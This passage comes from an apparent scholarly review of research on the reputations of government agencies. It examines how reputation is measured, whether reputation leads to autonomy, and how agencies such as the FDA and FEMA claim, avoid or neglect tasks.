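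The two multidimensional surveys barely measure uniqueness. Overman and colleagues wrote two statements about it, that another organization would find the job difficult and that replacing the agency would make the service worse. They dropped both in the first round of cuts, which removed statements that seemed hard for respondents to answer. Son also tried the second statement and discarded it, keeping only a vaguer one about the agency's added value. People may find it hard to imagine another agency doing the job, but according to the theory, politicians' deference depends on their beliefs about whether another agency could do it.

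### What legislators say

*A Dynamic Measure of Bureaucratic Reputation*, by the political scientist Luca Bellodi, measures agencies' reputations from legislators' speeches. According to Bocconi University's summary, he collected 40 years of speeches by members of Congress and the British Parliament that mentioned 465 agencies. A computer model estimated how likely an agency's name was to appear in the same context as words for high or low reputation and efficiency. The method gives scores for many agencies over many years, including past years that a new survey could not measure.

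Bellodi checked the scores against known events. The score of the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, fell after the Windrush scandal, in which the ministry treated long-settled Caribbean immigrants as if they had no right to live in the country. The US Environmental Protection Agency's score declined steadily and that of Britain's Department of Health improved over about 30 years.

The scores also reflect party politics. Members of the governing party speak more favorably of agencies than opposition members do. This gap is wider in the United States than in Britain, and smaller for more independent agencies. The long decline in the Environmental Protection Agency's scores could therefore mean that legislators came to think it less competent, or that environmental regulation became more partisan. In Son's survey, by contrast, people's politics was barely related to how they rated the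 Korean regulator.

Measuring reputation by legislators' speeches only partly answers the charge of circularity. Legislators are an important audience, but they also decide how much freedom an agency gets. A senator who has already decided to give an agency more power has good reason to praise it on the floor, so the praise may be part of that decision rather than its cause.

### Does reputation produce autonomy?

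The surveys find a link between reputation and support for autonomy. In South Korea the correlation between the regulator's overall reputation and support for its autonomy was 0.52, so one could account for roughly a quarter of the variation in the other. The link isn't true by definition, because it doesn't always appear. *Measuring Reputational Signals Regarding Public Sector Professions* found no significant association between elected officials' signals about teachers and support for teachers' autonomy.

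But all of this concerns whether people say an agency should have autonomy, not whether it has any. The same respondents also gave both their opinion of the agency and their view of its autonomy. Someone who trusts government in general may like an agency and want to leave it alone, without either opinion causing the other. Research on actual autonomy is scarce. Bustos (2021) reviewed 53 articles on the effects of reputation and found three that dealt with autonomy and two with bureaucratic power.

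In *Bureaucratic Capacity and Bureaucratic Discretion* (2007), MacDonald and Franko compared US agencies' performance grades with the limits Congress placed on their discretion, and found that Congress tended to leave more discretion to agencies with better grades. Because the graders did not set the limits, this finding is less open to the charge of circularity than one based on praise in a speech. But it doesn't isolate the effect of reputation, since legislators may have reacted to the same failures the graders saw, whatever anyone else believed about the agency.

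Forecasts offer a cleaner measure of performance because they can later be checked against what happened. Krause and Douglas (2005), in *Institutional Design versus Reputational Effects on Bureaucratic Performance*, compared economic and budget forecasts by US agencies that differ in their independence from politicians. If independence kept forecasters honest, the more independent agencies should have done better. Krause and Douglas found little difference in quality and inferred that concern for a professional reputation disciplines all of the agencies. That may be right, but they did not measure reputation, and forecasters who share the same data, training and methods might do about equally well without worrying about their reputations.

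A later study, Krause and Corder's *Explaining Bureaucratic Optimism* (2007), found that agencies do not all care equally about their reputations. It compared economic forecasts by the Office of Management and Budget, which works directly for the president, with those of the Social Security Administration, a more stable organization. Krause and Corder reasoned that staff in a less stable agency would worry less about looking incompetent years later. The budget office's forecasts were more optimistic, and the gap was wider for forecasts further into the future. This pattern is harder to explain by shared methods. But the study covered only two agencies, and the budget office's closeness to the president could account for much of the difference, since presidents like optimistic forecasts and have more use for them over a long horizon.

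An agency's autonomy may also affect its reputation. In *The Structural Origins of Bureaucratic Reputation* (2020), Bellodi studied how US agencies' reputations in Congress changed after structural reforms. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in reformed agencies with the change over the same period in agencies that were not reformed. In preliminary results, Bellodi found that agencies with more independence and wider powers were more likely to build a good reputation, even when Congress disagreed with them ideologically.

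This is the only one of these studies designed to separate cause from effect, and it tests the reverse of Carpenter's main claim. As is common with this method, the results could be skewed because Congress may have strengthened agencies whose standing was already rising. Reputation and autonomy could also each increase the other, as they did at the Post Office, where each new program gave officials another chance to impress people. If so, a correlation between the two can't show how much of an agency's autonomy came from its reputation.

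## When agencies claim authority over a new technology

Jurisdictional claims are easier to study than autonomy, because an agency makes them in public and usually on a known date. A researcher can check what officials had just learned about the technology when they made the claim, and which other agencies were interested in it. Maor (2010), in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, does this for four technologies over which the FDA claimed authority: gene therapy, complex laboratory tests, human tissue transplants and human cloning.

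### Why a threat should lead to a claim

Maor's model, which has no equations, predicts that a regulator is most likely to announce authority over a new technology when its reputation is at stake. This tends to happen after the regulator receives new information that the technology could do serious harm, or after a rival regulator either tries to formalize its own authority over the technology or fails to do so despite an official duty.

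Staying silent about a new technology becomes riskier for an agency's reputation when new information shows that the technology is dangerous. While it looks harmless, few people ask why an agency has left it alone. Once they learn that it can kill, they want to know who should have stopped it, and they will probably decide that it was whichever agency already handles similar products. A medicines regulator could answer that its statute does not mention the new treatment, but patients' families are unlikely to find this convincing.

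A rival that formalizes its authority threatens the agency's reputational uniqueness, because politicians then have an alternative to the agency. The agency also has a reason to act quickly, since a rival is harder to displace once it has rules, staff and firms used to dealing with it. If a rival instead neglects its duty, it leaves a visible gap in regulation, and the agency may get some of the blame for an accident.

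In all these situations the agency claims authority over the technology to avoid a loss, so the claim is defensive even though it enlarges the agency's jurisdiction. Niskanen's budget-maximizing official would want that authority from the start, provided it came with money, whereas a regulator of the kind Maor describes may ignore the technology for years and then claim authority over it without any new funds.

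Maor's account also departs from the rule that agencies avoid tasks that would make them look weak. That rule covers only the danger of doing a task badly, but an agency can also look weak by standing aside. If a threat makes standing aside the greater danger, the agency should claim the task even if it has no record of doing it well, since competence is not one of Maor's triggers.

### Human tissue

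The tissue case fits the first trigger closely. Surgeons had long transplanted bone, skin, corneas and tendons, and the FDA already regulated some tissues as medical devices. In 1991, seven people were found to have caught HIV from the organs and tissue of one donor who had tested negative (Zoon 2001, Senate testimony by the head of the FDA's biologics center). A government working group then told the agency to keep asserting jurisdiction over tissues one product at a time.

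The background section of the FDA's *Human Tissue Intended for Transplantation* (1997) credits a House hearing on October 15, 1993, with speeding up regulation. Witnesses testified that sellers were offering tissue from abroad with little record of how the donors had died or whether anyone had tested them. The commissioner ordered an immediate investigation, according to the FDA's *Compliance Program*, and the agency soon confirmed that poorly screened tissue was on offer. On December 14, sixty days after the hearing, it issued a rule that took effect the same day and covered tissue already in storage.

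The FDA based the rule on its power to stop communicable diseases from spreading between states or from abroad. It had used this power to regulate milk, shellfish, turtles and bristle brushes. The rule required tissue banks to screen and test donors and keep records. They did not have to prove that each product was safe and effective before supplying it, as they would have if the agency had declared all tissue to be a drug.

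This case has no obvious rival regulator. The FDA left whole organs to the Health Resources and Services Administration, which already oversaw organ transplants. It also left out sperm, eggs and other reproductive tissue, possibly because California and New York already regulated in that area. Congress was trying to give the FDA more authority. That fall Representative Ron Wyden, who had chaired the hearing, and Senator Paul Simon introduced a bill to put the agency's biologics center in charge of minimally processed tissue, according to The Gray Sheet's *Human tissue hearing*. The hearing exposed the FDA to a charge of inaction, as Maor's model requires, but an agency that simply did what influential legislators wanted could have issued the same rule.

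The FDA kept this jurisdiction. In 1995 a tissue processor sued after the agency held up its shipments. A court temporarily stopped the FDA from detaining some of the shipments, and the two sides later settled. The agency made the rule final in 1997. By November 2000 it had carried out 380 inspections, though Zoon acknowledged a finding that 36 tissue banks had never been inspected. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's authority over stem cell mixtures that doctors made from patients' own fat.

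### Gene therapy

The FDA had an obvious rival in gene therapy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974 to advise on experiments that combine genetic material from different organisms. By 1982 much of the early fear about this research had faded, and the committee was running short of work. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, it found a new mission when a working group recommended in 1983 that it review the first proposals to transfer genes into people. The NIH published the plan on January 5, 1984.

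That December, the FDA announced in a policy statement that it would treat genetic material used in gene therapy trials like other biological drugs. The timing fits Maor's second trigger. No approved trial had begun, so the agency could hardly have been reacting to news of injured patients.

The FDA made a fuller claim on October 14, 1993, in a notice about its existing legal powers. It defined gene therapy products broadly, as Sherkow notes in *Writing Definitions in Rewriting Nature* (2022), to include any product containing genetic material that doctors give patients to change how their genes work or to alter the biology of living cells. Researchers needed the agency's permission before starting a trial. Richard Merrill, a law professor and former FDA chief counsel, told the President's Council on Bioethics that the FDA also invited comments on whether the claim was lawful and answered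 them in later notices (*Biotechnology and Public Policy*, 2003).

The 1993 notice fits the second trigger less well than the 1984 statement does, because the NIH committee had reviewed its first gene therapy proposal in 1989 and its role was no longer new by then. The case therefore supports the model more strongly if the 1984 statement counts as the claim. The model would be easier to test if it predicted how soon a claim should follow a threat.

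For years the FDA and the NIH shared oversight of gene therapy trials. Merrill had likened the arrangement to a forced marriage in an article, and told the council that neither the FDA nor the NIH's director had been happy with it at first. In 1995 the agencies agreed to decide jointly which trials the committee should examine, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. Grens reports in *The NIH Loosens Grip on Gene Therapy Trials* that in 2018 the heads of both agencies proposed leaving the safety of trials to the FDA alone. The FDA may have prevailed more because of its legal powers than its reputation. The NIH's rules applied mainly to institutions that took its money, while the FDA could block a trial regardless of who paid for it.

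### Human cloning

On February 23, 1997, the public learned that Scottish scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. On December 5, the physicist Richard Seed announced that he intended to clone human beings. Thirty-eight days later, Michael Friedman, the FDA's acting commissioner, claimed on a public radio talk show that the FDA had jurisdiction over human cloning and that anyone who tried it without the agency's permission would be breaking the law.

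Javitt and Hudson, in *Regulating (for the Benefit of) Future Persons*, trace how the FDA's claim of authority over cloning developed. In October 1998 the agency wrote to the boards that review research on human subjects, saying that researchers who wanted to attempt cloning would have to apply for permission to test a new drug, and that it would refuse until they had resolved major safety questions. This amounted to a ban, but the FDA issued no rule and never specified which part of the cloning process was the drug. Javitt and Hudson conclude that the agency had chosen the result it wanted and was still looking for a legal theory to support it.

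The FDA would have had difficulty justifying its authority over cloning under the definition of a drug. A drug must be intended to treat or diagnose disease or to affect the structure or function of the body, and Merrill noted that the agency had not said whether the relevant body was the mother's or the clone's. He thought the claim was a stretch, though perhaps a legitimate one. James Benson, a former acting commissioner who spoke at the same session, joked that the FDA would have to define the mother as a manufacturing plant. Officials also argued that cloned embryos were biological products for treating infertility, which the law professor Lars Noah called a "remarkable claim", according to California Healthline's *FDA Authority to Restrict Cloning Debatable*.

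The first trigger fits, since Seed's announcement turned a remote danger into one the agency might soon have to answer for. No other regulator was competing for the task, but Congress was considering its own ban. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, one argument in the Senate's 1998 debate for postponing a law was that the FDA had promised to stop any cloning attempt. Several cloning bills failed over the following years. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* records that the House defeated one in 2007 by 213 votes to 204.

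No would-be cloner had tested the claim in court when Javitt and Hudson wrote in 2003. They thought it had still deterred people from trying to clone a human being, at least in public. A claim can therefore be useful to an agency even if a judge might reject it.

Cloning is the clearest of the four cases in which an agency claimed a task that could easily have made it look weak. The FDA had never overseen human cloning, and many of the objections to cloning were moral. Benson told the council that the agency was very good at judging scientific evidence and running a regulatory process but should not make moral decisions. He also said that its budget had barely changed in a decade.

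However, the FDA needed few inspectors or reviewers to forbid something that nobody was yet doing, and it had no established industry to fight. Merrill contrasted cloning with the fertility treatments that clinics were already selling. Calling those treatments drugs would have made them illegal at once, because the FDA had not approved any of them. In the 1970s, the agency had declined to treat all intrauterine contraceptive devices as drugs for a similar reason. So the FDA may have claimed authority over cloning and left most fertility treatment alone mainly because a claim over cloning had fewer opponents.

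### Laboratory tests

A claim over an established industry is much harder to act on, as the FDA found with laboratory-developed tests. A laboratory designs and runs these tests itself, unlike the kits that a manufacturer sells to many laboratories. The FDA regulates kits as medical devices under a 1976 law. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a separate agency in the same department, oversees laboratory quality under a program that Congress strengthened in 1988.

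The FDA has claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests since 1992, but for decades it mostly chose not to enforce the rules for devices against them. This policy, which it called "enforcement discretion", let the agency assert its authority without reviewing thousands of tests. It also carried a reputational risk that Maor's triggers do not account for, because an agency that has claimed authority over a product is easier to blame when the product harms someone.

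Maor examines a claim of authority the FDA made in 2006, when it published draft guidance under which it would start regulating tests that use an algorithm to combine several measurements, for example to estimate the risk that a cancer will return. In the same year CMS dropped a plan for special standards for laboratories that do genetic testing. This looks like the part of the second trigger in which a rival fails to act, though CMS was abandoning its own plan and it is debatable whether it had an official duty to carry it out.

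The FDA never finalized this guidance. Jim O'Neill, who worked for the health department in those years, claimed in 2014 that he had personally kept the agency from regulating some of the companies behind such tests, according to STAT's *Trump's win puts future oversight of lab-made tests in jeopardy*. The same article reports that the department revoked the agency's authority over laboratory tests during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the Biden administration later restored it. An agency's superiors can thus prevent it from acting on a claim of authority, even though it may not need their permission to announce one.

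Congress considered settling the matter with the VALID Act, a bill to create a new system for regulating tests, but did not pass it in 2022. The next year the FDA proposed a rule. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that opposed the rule, pointed out that the agency had never before used formal rulemaking to set out an authority it had asserted for 31 years. McCarty (2023) reports in *FDA's draft rule on lab-developed tests not necessarily the last word* that the 83-page proposal dealt at length with whether the agency had the legal power to issue it.

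By this time CMS was hardly a rival to the FDA. In January 2024 CMS and the FDA said in a joint statement that CMS's laboratory program was separate from FDA oversight in scope and purpose. The events just before the rule therefore do not fit the second trigger, unless that trigger also covers a legislature that fails to act.

The FDA published the final rule on May 6, 2024. The laboratories' trade association sued, and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) followed in August. In its complaint, AMP (2024) called the rule a "power grab" that would cost laboratories tens of billions of dollars by the FDA's own estimate. On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court in eastern Texas ruled that the FDA had no statutory authority over these tests and struck down the rule weeks before its first deadline, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The LDT Final Rule Bites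 the Dust* (2025). The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally withdrew the rule that September.

The agency's long inaction gave its opponents an argument. Jordan wrote that the FDA had occasionally claimed this authority since 1988 but had not acted on it until 2024. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2025) disputes this, and the FDA had in fact sent warning letters to a few laboratories. Still, a few letters over three decades were weak evidence that the agency regulated the field.

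The FDA also issued its rule on laboratory tests at an unlucky time. Since the 1980s, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice known as Chevron deference. Merrill warned in 2003 that the cloning claim might not qualify because the agency had made it so informally. The rule on laboratory tests had gone through the full procedure, but less than two months after the FDA issued it, the Supreme Court abandoned Chevron deference in *Loper Bright*. Judges now have to decide for themselves what unclear laws mean, which makes an agency's claim of authority harder to defend in court.

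### Tobacco

Tobacco was not among Maor's four cases, and it is difficult to explain with the model. For decades the FDA said that it had no authority over cigarettes unless their makers advertised health benefits. In 1980 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's refusal to regulate them. In August 1996 the FDA reversed itself and issued a rule to keep cigarettes and smokeless tobacco from minors. It argued that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it.

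Information about the harm cannot explain this timing. The Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but the FDA made no general claim of authority for more than thirty years. In the 1990s, officials learned mainly about the companies. Internal documents and testimony indicated that manufacturers knew nicotine was addictive and controlled how much of it smokers received. This helped the FDA argue that the companies intended their products to affect the body, as the legal definition of a drug requires.

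Competition from a rival agency does not fit the case either. The Federal Trade Commission had policed cigarette advertising since the 1960s and was not trying to extend its authority to the rest of the industry. The changes closest in time to the claim were the arrival of a commissioner, David Kessler, who wanted to act, and a president, Bill Clinton, who supported the rule. Benson, who places the decision to regulate in 1993, recalled that the decision attracted enormous media attention, which made the rules a higher priority for the agency. This attention could count as a reputational threat, because retreating after so much publicity would have looked weak. But the publicity followed the decision, so it may explain why the agency persisted, though not why it started.

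In March 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that if cigarettes were drug-delivery devices, the FDA would have to ban them because it had found them dangerous, but Congress clearly did not want a ban. The justices also noted that Congress had passed several tobacco laws while the agency was denying that it had authority. Those denials had kept the FDA out of a fight with a powerful industry, but they helped defeat its later claim.

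In 2009, Congress passed a law giving the agency authority over tobacco products. The agency then had to create and staff a new center to carry out the law, according to an interview in CCBJ's *The FDA*. The agency's earlier failed claim may have helped the law pass by keeping the issue in the news and showing what federal rules might look like. But the law came 13 years and two changes of president after the rule, so the claim was at most one of several causes.

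### Threats that produced no claim

All four cases in Maor's study end in a claim, so they can show that threats often come before claims, but not that an agency is more likely to claim a technology after a threat than without one, as the model requires. If serious hazards came to light in forty new technologies and the FDA claimed four of them, a threat would have preceded every claim, yet only one threat in ten would have led to a claim. To judge whether that rate was high, a researcher would also need to know how often the agency claims technologies when nothing threatens its reputation.

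Some threats clearly did not lead an agency to claim authority. At the 2003 council session, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama raised the example of injecting a single sperm into an egg. Even some practitioners had doubts about the safety of this fertility treatment, but the FDA had not intervened. In 2001, however, it had stepped in to stop clinics from transferring material from one woman's egg into another's. Fukuyama asked whether this was arbitrary. Merrill did not know the case but denied that the agency acted on whim. He said it regulates fewer activities than a strict reading of its statute would allow, so it has to be selective.

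The FDA can be selective because its legal definitions are flexible. According to a food and drug law casebook that Merrill co-wrote and Sherkow quotes, the agency has sometimes read these definitions broadly to expand its power and sometimes narrowly to avoid products it did not want to regulate. Sherkow also describes how the FDA published a draft policy on medical software in 1987 and later withdrew it without replacing it, although software was becoming critical to patient care. Maor studied regulators' silence in later work, but the 2010 model covers only the decision to speak.

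The triggers are also so broad that someone who already knows an agency claimed a technology can usually find a threat that preceded the claim. Nearly all serious new technologies produce some alarming information, and most fall close to at least one other agency's jurisdiction. Researchers could test the model more rigorously by listing the threats first, without knowing which technologies the agency went on to claim.

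Meat grown from animal cells provides a later example. *Conflict Over Cell-Based Meat* (2019) describes how the FDA and the Department of Agriculture disputed control of it throughout 2018, when their statutory powers overlapped and federal guidance did not settle the matter. The product was not yet on sale in the United States, and nobody had shown that it caused serious harm, so competition between the agencies probably influenced their claims more than new information did. In March 2019 they agreed that the FDA would oversee the growing of the cells and the Department of Agriculture would take over at harvest for livestock and poultry.

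This case also involves an unusual agency, the FDA, which had a strong reputation to protect and which people already expected to keep dangerous medical products away from them. Maor, Gilad and Wilson propose in *Reputation, Blame Avoidance and Regulatory Behaviour* that regulators pay more attention to their reputations the more they believe that their autonomy and survival depend on what their audiences think. If so, the same threat might have much less effect on an agency that few people watch or that nobody would think to blame. Such an agency may also have a narrower statute, which would leave it less room to claim authority.

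## When agencies avoid or neglect a task

Maor's model of jurisdictional claims covers agencies that speak up about something new. Agencies often do the opposite, either by staying away from a task or by keeping it and doing very little. Task avoidance includes both.

An agency can refuse a new task, as the FBI long did with drug enforcement. It can ask to shed a task it already has, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did with its plan for merging the railroads. It can hand a task to another body, as Strategic Command gladly did with collision warnings. Neglect is harder to spot because the agency keeps its power but hardly uses it, as the Fed did with mortgage lending before 2008. An agency can also stay silent, as the FDA did about medical software after withdrawing its draft policy.

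An agency's silence about a task counts as avoidance only if the agency could have acted and didn't. A regulator may say nothing about its bank inspections simply because they are going well.

### Avoiding blame is something else

The political scientist Christopher Hood studies how officials avoid blame, and agencies clearly avoid some tasks for this reason. In *Taking Stock*, Maor uses Hood's work to classify regulators' responses to criticism. Regulators can avoid blame passively, by staying silent, or actively, by denying that there is a problem or by admitting the problem but denying responsibility for it. They can also accept responsibility, or change the subject to something they have done well.

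Blame avoidance is an aim, whereas task avoidance is a pattern of work, and either can occur without the other. An agency can carry out a task in full and still work hard to deflect blame for the results. It can also give up a task for reasons unrelated to blame, as Strategic Command did, mainly to get its people back.

Wanting to avoid blame also predicts little when an agency has several audiences that want different things, as Carpenter and Krause stress. A bank regulator that stays out of a dispute over fees avoids angering the banks but risks angering their customers. Since either choice brings some blame, predicting what the agency will do requires knowing whose blame its officials fear most and what they hope to be admired for. These fears and hopes will differ between agencies. As Maor points out, audiences expect different things of different agencies, so the same behavior can damage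 one agency's reputation but not another's.

### When a bank regulator answers its critics

Maor, Gilad and Ben-Nun Bloom (2013), in *Organizational Reputation, Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence*, examined when Israel's banking regulator replied to publicly expressed opinions about it, comparing its areas of work from 1998 to mid-2009. The regulator tended to keep silent about areas in which it had a strong reputation and about matters outside its distinct jurisdiction. It tended to reply to opinions about core areas in which its reputation was weaker and areas in which its reputation was still forming.

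The regulator probably had a different reason for each kind of silence. Criticism does little harm to an agency that people already think well of, and a reply would only draw attention to the criticism. When a problem is outside the agency's jurisdiction, a reply could lead people to start associating the agency with it.

Maor reports a similar pattern at the Federal Reserve, citing a 2019 study by Moschella and Pinto. When there was more concern that the Fed's policies might be reversed, its officials spoke less about inflation and economic activity, where its reputation was secure, and more about easing credit and regulating the financial system as a whole, where its reputation was weak or not yet established.

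Critics argue that the media may drive some of the pattern. Maor replies that agencies vary their communication by area of work and type of accusation, which suggests that they plan it. This does not fully answer the objection, because journalists may also put the most pressure on an agency where its reputation is weakest. Politicians may also tell an agency to keep quiet. Silence also takes organization, because someone has to control who speaks to the press and penalize staff who break the rules.

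Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom (2015), in *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication*, studied the same regulator's replies from 1996 to 2012. They used multinomial logistic regression, which estimates how the features of an accusation change the probability of each type of response. The regulator was more likely to acknowledge a problem when critics said that regulation was too lenient, although it mostly blamed others. It was more likely to deny the charge when they said that regulation was excessive.

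A regulator that acknowledges a problem but blames someone else can side with worried customers without admitting that it failed them. Gilad and colleagues suggest that outsiders could exploit this by framing their complaints around an agency's known weaknesses. A bank that wants lighter rules would then do better to argue that the current rules leave customers unprotected than to complain about their cost.

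The regulator does not always respond this way. In its *Reaction to the publication of the report of the parliamentary inquiry*, the Bank of Israel, the central bank that houses the regulator, rejected the inquiry's criticism. It said the report had ignored measures to reduce lending to large borrowers, and credited effective supervision with keeping the financial system stable. The bank seems to have flatly denied being lenient, on a subject in which it took pride. One statement cannot overturn a statistical tendency, but it may show that an agency finds a parliamentary inquiry harder to ignore or appease than a newspaper columnist.

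A rival can also prompt an agency to speak. In 2026 the Israel Competition Authority declared the five largest banking groups a "concentration group" and issued directives about deposits. The Bank of Israel published its own position, which began by listing what it had done over the years to promote competition between banks. One would expect this from Maor's account of rivals and jurisdictional claims.

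### Press coverage and FDA warning letters

A regulator can reply to its critics without changing anything else it does, so the Israeli studies cannot show whether criticism also makes an agency work harder. Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013) come closer in *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, which measures how long two of the FDA's drug enforcement divisions took to decide on warning letters. These letters tell companies that they have broken the rules.

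Nearly all the criticism of these divisions was that they enforced the law too little. This called into question how well the FDA performed its best-known role, protecting consumers. The divisions decided faster when press coverage of this role became more critical and took longer when it became more favorable. Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan found this effect only in periods of relatively heavy coverage.

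The slowdown after praise is more surprising than the speed-up. It suggests that a good reputation for a core task can lead an agency to ease off, much as the Israeli regulator felt no need to discuss areas in which people already trusted it. Serious violations produce angry coverage and may also be easier to decide quickly, so the speed-up could be a response to the violations themselves rather than to the coverage. The speed of a letter also doesn't measure its quality.

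Publicly visible enforcement may be partly for show. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (2026) describes a way around this problem, using a scandal that implicated some offices of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Outsiders could not see how many investigations each office was running, but the commission's leaders could, and Congress could put pressure on those leaders. If the implicated offices increased their investigations, they were probably not trying to impress the markets or the public. Work that the public cannot see may therefore still protect an office's reputation with its superiors.

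### Which tasks lose attention

An agency that puts more effort into one task usually has less for another. Gilad (2015), in *Political pressures, organizational identity, and attention to tasks*, compares Britain's Financial Services Authority with Israel's Supervisor of Banks in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Both faced similarly strong pressure to do more about firms that mistreated their customers. Gilad argues that each responded according to its own idea of what kind of agency it was, and that this affected how much attention it paid to whether firms had enough capital and ready cash.

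The agencies responded differently to similar pressure, although people usually explain neglect by a lack of pressure or money. The comparison also shows how an agency can neglect a task without anyone deciding to. Supervisors who spend the week on complaints about misleading sales have less time to ask whether a bank could survive a run. Few people outside the agency will object, because customers can tell when a firm has overcharged them but not when it is short of capital. With only two cases, however, other differences between the countries' banks and governments could account for much of the contrast.

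An agency's idea of itself may also help explain the Fed's record on consumer protection. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 required the Fed and other regulators to encourage banks to lend in the poorer neighborhoods they served. *Broken Promises* argues that this fundamentally conflicted with the Fed's idea of itself. Its officials valued neutrality and efficiency, but the act called for taking sides in local conflicts in the name of justice. On this view, neither capture by the banks nor a general turn toward deregulation fully explains why the policy disappointed its supporters. The same might be true of high-cost mortgages, where the Fed's stated reasons for holding back were mostly about whether rules would work.

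An agency's identity is what its staff believe the agency is for, as distinct from its reputation, which is what outsiders believe. Officials who neglect a task because it seems foreign to them may go on neglecting it even when this starts to damage the agency's reputation.

### Withholding help from another agency

Many tasks need more than one agency, so an agency can also avoid a task by not cooperating. Busuioc compared Europol and Frontex and traced the police's reluctance to cooperate to fear of a rival. She also expects agencies to avoid joint work so far from their core tasks that success would barely improve their reputation. Her evidence comes from documents and 21 interviews with people who worked at or with the two bodies.

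National police forces built their reputations by solving cases at home. One interviewee said the hero in law enforcement is "the guy who solves the case", and that officers feared Europol would take the credit if they shared information with it. Others said investigators worried that Europol would find leads in several more countries and make a simple case unmanageable. Europol tried to win the police over by publicizing its successes. Busuioc thinks this may have made things worse, because each success confirmed to the police that Europol was a competitor.

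The police did work with other countries, but often outside Europol's formal systems. According to a House of Lords report that Busuioc cites, up to 80 percent of the information that countries' liaison offices exchanged with each other bypassed those systems. This supports Busuioc's view that the police objected to sharing through Europol more than to international work, since a force that found foreign cases too much trouble would have avoided informal exchanges too. But officers also had practical reasons to prefer people they knew. Some feared that a leak would ruin an undercover operation, and they might have had the same fear about a body with no interest in taking credit.

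Border authorities were happier to work with Frontex, partly because the guards it sent came from other countries' forces and the host country stayed in charge. Busuioc also asked about a proposal to give Frontex its own border guards. National officials who had praised the existing arrangement strongly opposed the proposal, and one predicted that "the problem of Europol can become the problem of Frontex". This evidence is useful because the agencies and the subject stayed the same and only the threat of competition changed, but it relies on what officials said about a plan rather than what they did once it was in place.

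### FEMA gives up civil defense

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the US government's response to disasters, moved away from preparing for nuclear war and gained a strong reputation for handling hurricanes and floods, which it then lost. Roberts (2004), in *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003*, tells most of this story using archives, interviews with 23 current and former senior employees and others who knew the agency, and a count of favorable and unfavorable newspaper editorials.

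A 1948 report to the secretary of defense proposed a civil defense organization that would also help in natural disasters. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the start of the Korean War, a series of agencies concentrated on preparing for nuclear attack. They still coordinated federal help in 180 major disasters between 1953 and mid-1964, but they spent far more of their resources on nuclear preparation. Roberts argues that these agencies had no reputation of their own and so worked on whatever politicians worried about most.

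President Carter created FEMA in 1979 from more than 100 programs that answered to 20 congressional committees. Its first director under President Reagan, Louis Giuffrida, wanted it to lead the response to terrorist attacks, although it lacked the money, staff and expertise. FEMA drew up a secret plan to take control of the country under martial law in a national crisis. In August 1984 Attorney General Smith objected that the agency was exceeding its role as a coordinator. Giuffrida resigned in 1985 after investigators looked into alleged fraud and mismanagement. Roberts writes that the episode discouraged FEMA from trying to expand its role again.

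FEMA was also bad at its more ordinary work of responding to natural disasters. Its response to Hurricane Hugo in 1989 was slow, and three days after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, the local emergency director asked on television where the cavalry was. A House committee called FEMA a "turkey farm" because presidents used it to find jobs for political appointees. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, found that about 38 percent of FEMA's staff and 27 percent of its budget, excluding the disaster relief fund, still went to national security emergencies, and told the agency to "demilitarize".

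James Lee Witt, who became director in 1993, largely followed this advice. He organized FEMA around an "all hazards" approach, which favors equipment and plans that are useful in any kind of disaster. In practice, FEMA focused on natural disasters because they are frequent and fairly predictable, and because skills such as evacuation carry over from one to the next. Witt asked a congressman who had introduced a bill to abolish FEMA to give him a year. Within a few years, President Clinton was calling FEMA the most popular agency in the federal government.

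FEMA's reputation had never been worse, so a good reputation cannot explain why it was free to make this change. The threat to its survival is a better explanation. But the Soviet Union had also just collapsed, expert reports had recommended the new priorities, and Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act in 1994. Witt was doing what his superiors wanted, which Kernell would call delegation.

It is also unclear how much of its new popularity FEMA earned through better work. Roberts concedes that Witt was lucky to have no catastrophic disaster in eight years, and that federal disaster spending rose. Presidents and members of Congress had their own reasons to like the agency. According to *The Political Economy of FEMA*, presidents declared disasters more often in states that mattered to them politically, and before 2003 more relief money went to states with members on the committees that oversaw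 FEMA. Witt told the Senate that "disasters are political events". He built support by helping politicians get reelected, unlike Pinchot and Wiley, whose support politicians found hard to resist.

The best evidence that reputation protected FEMA comes from the period after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The White House and FEMA's political leaders told a team to design a new approach that put counterterrorism first. They then changed course, and FEMA continued much as before while other agencies went through major changes. Roberts credits FEMA's reputation as an agency for natural disasters. This is plausible, although the FBI already claimed the leading role at the scene of an attack, which left less for FEMA to take on. But that reputation did not keep FEMA independent, and in March 2003 it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security.

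FEMA's standing collapsed after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. *Redirecting FEMA Toward Success*, a report written to accompany a House bill in early 2006, blamed the way the government had divided up emergency management and called for reuniting preparedness with response and recovery. Roberts, in *What Katrina Means for Emergency Management*, cautions that the storm showed the limits of the government's ability to deal with a catastrophe but revealed little about how well it could handle the disasters that happen every year. FEMA had earned its reputation by handling those ordinary disasters, but people then judged it on its response to a catastrophe.

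### Core tasks and other tasks

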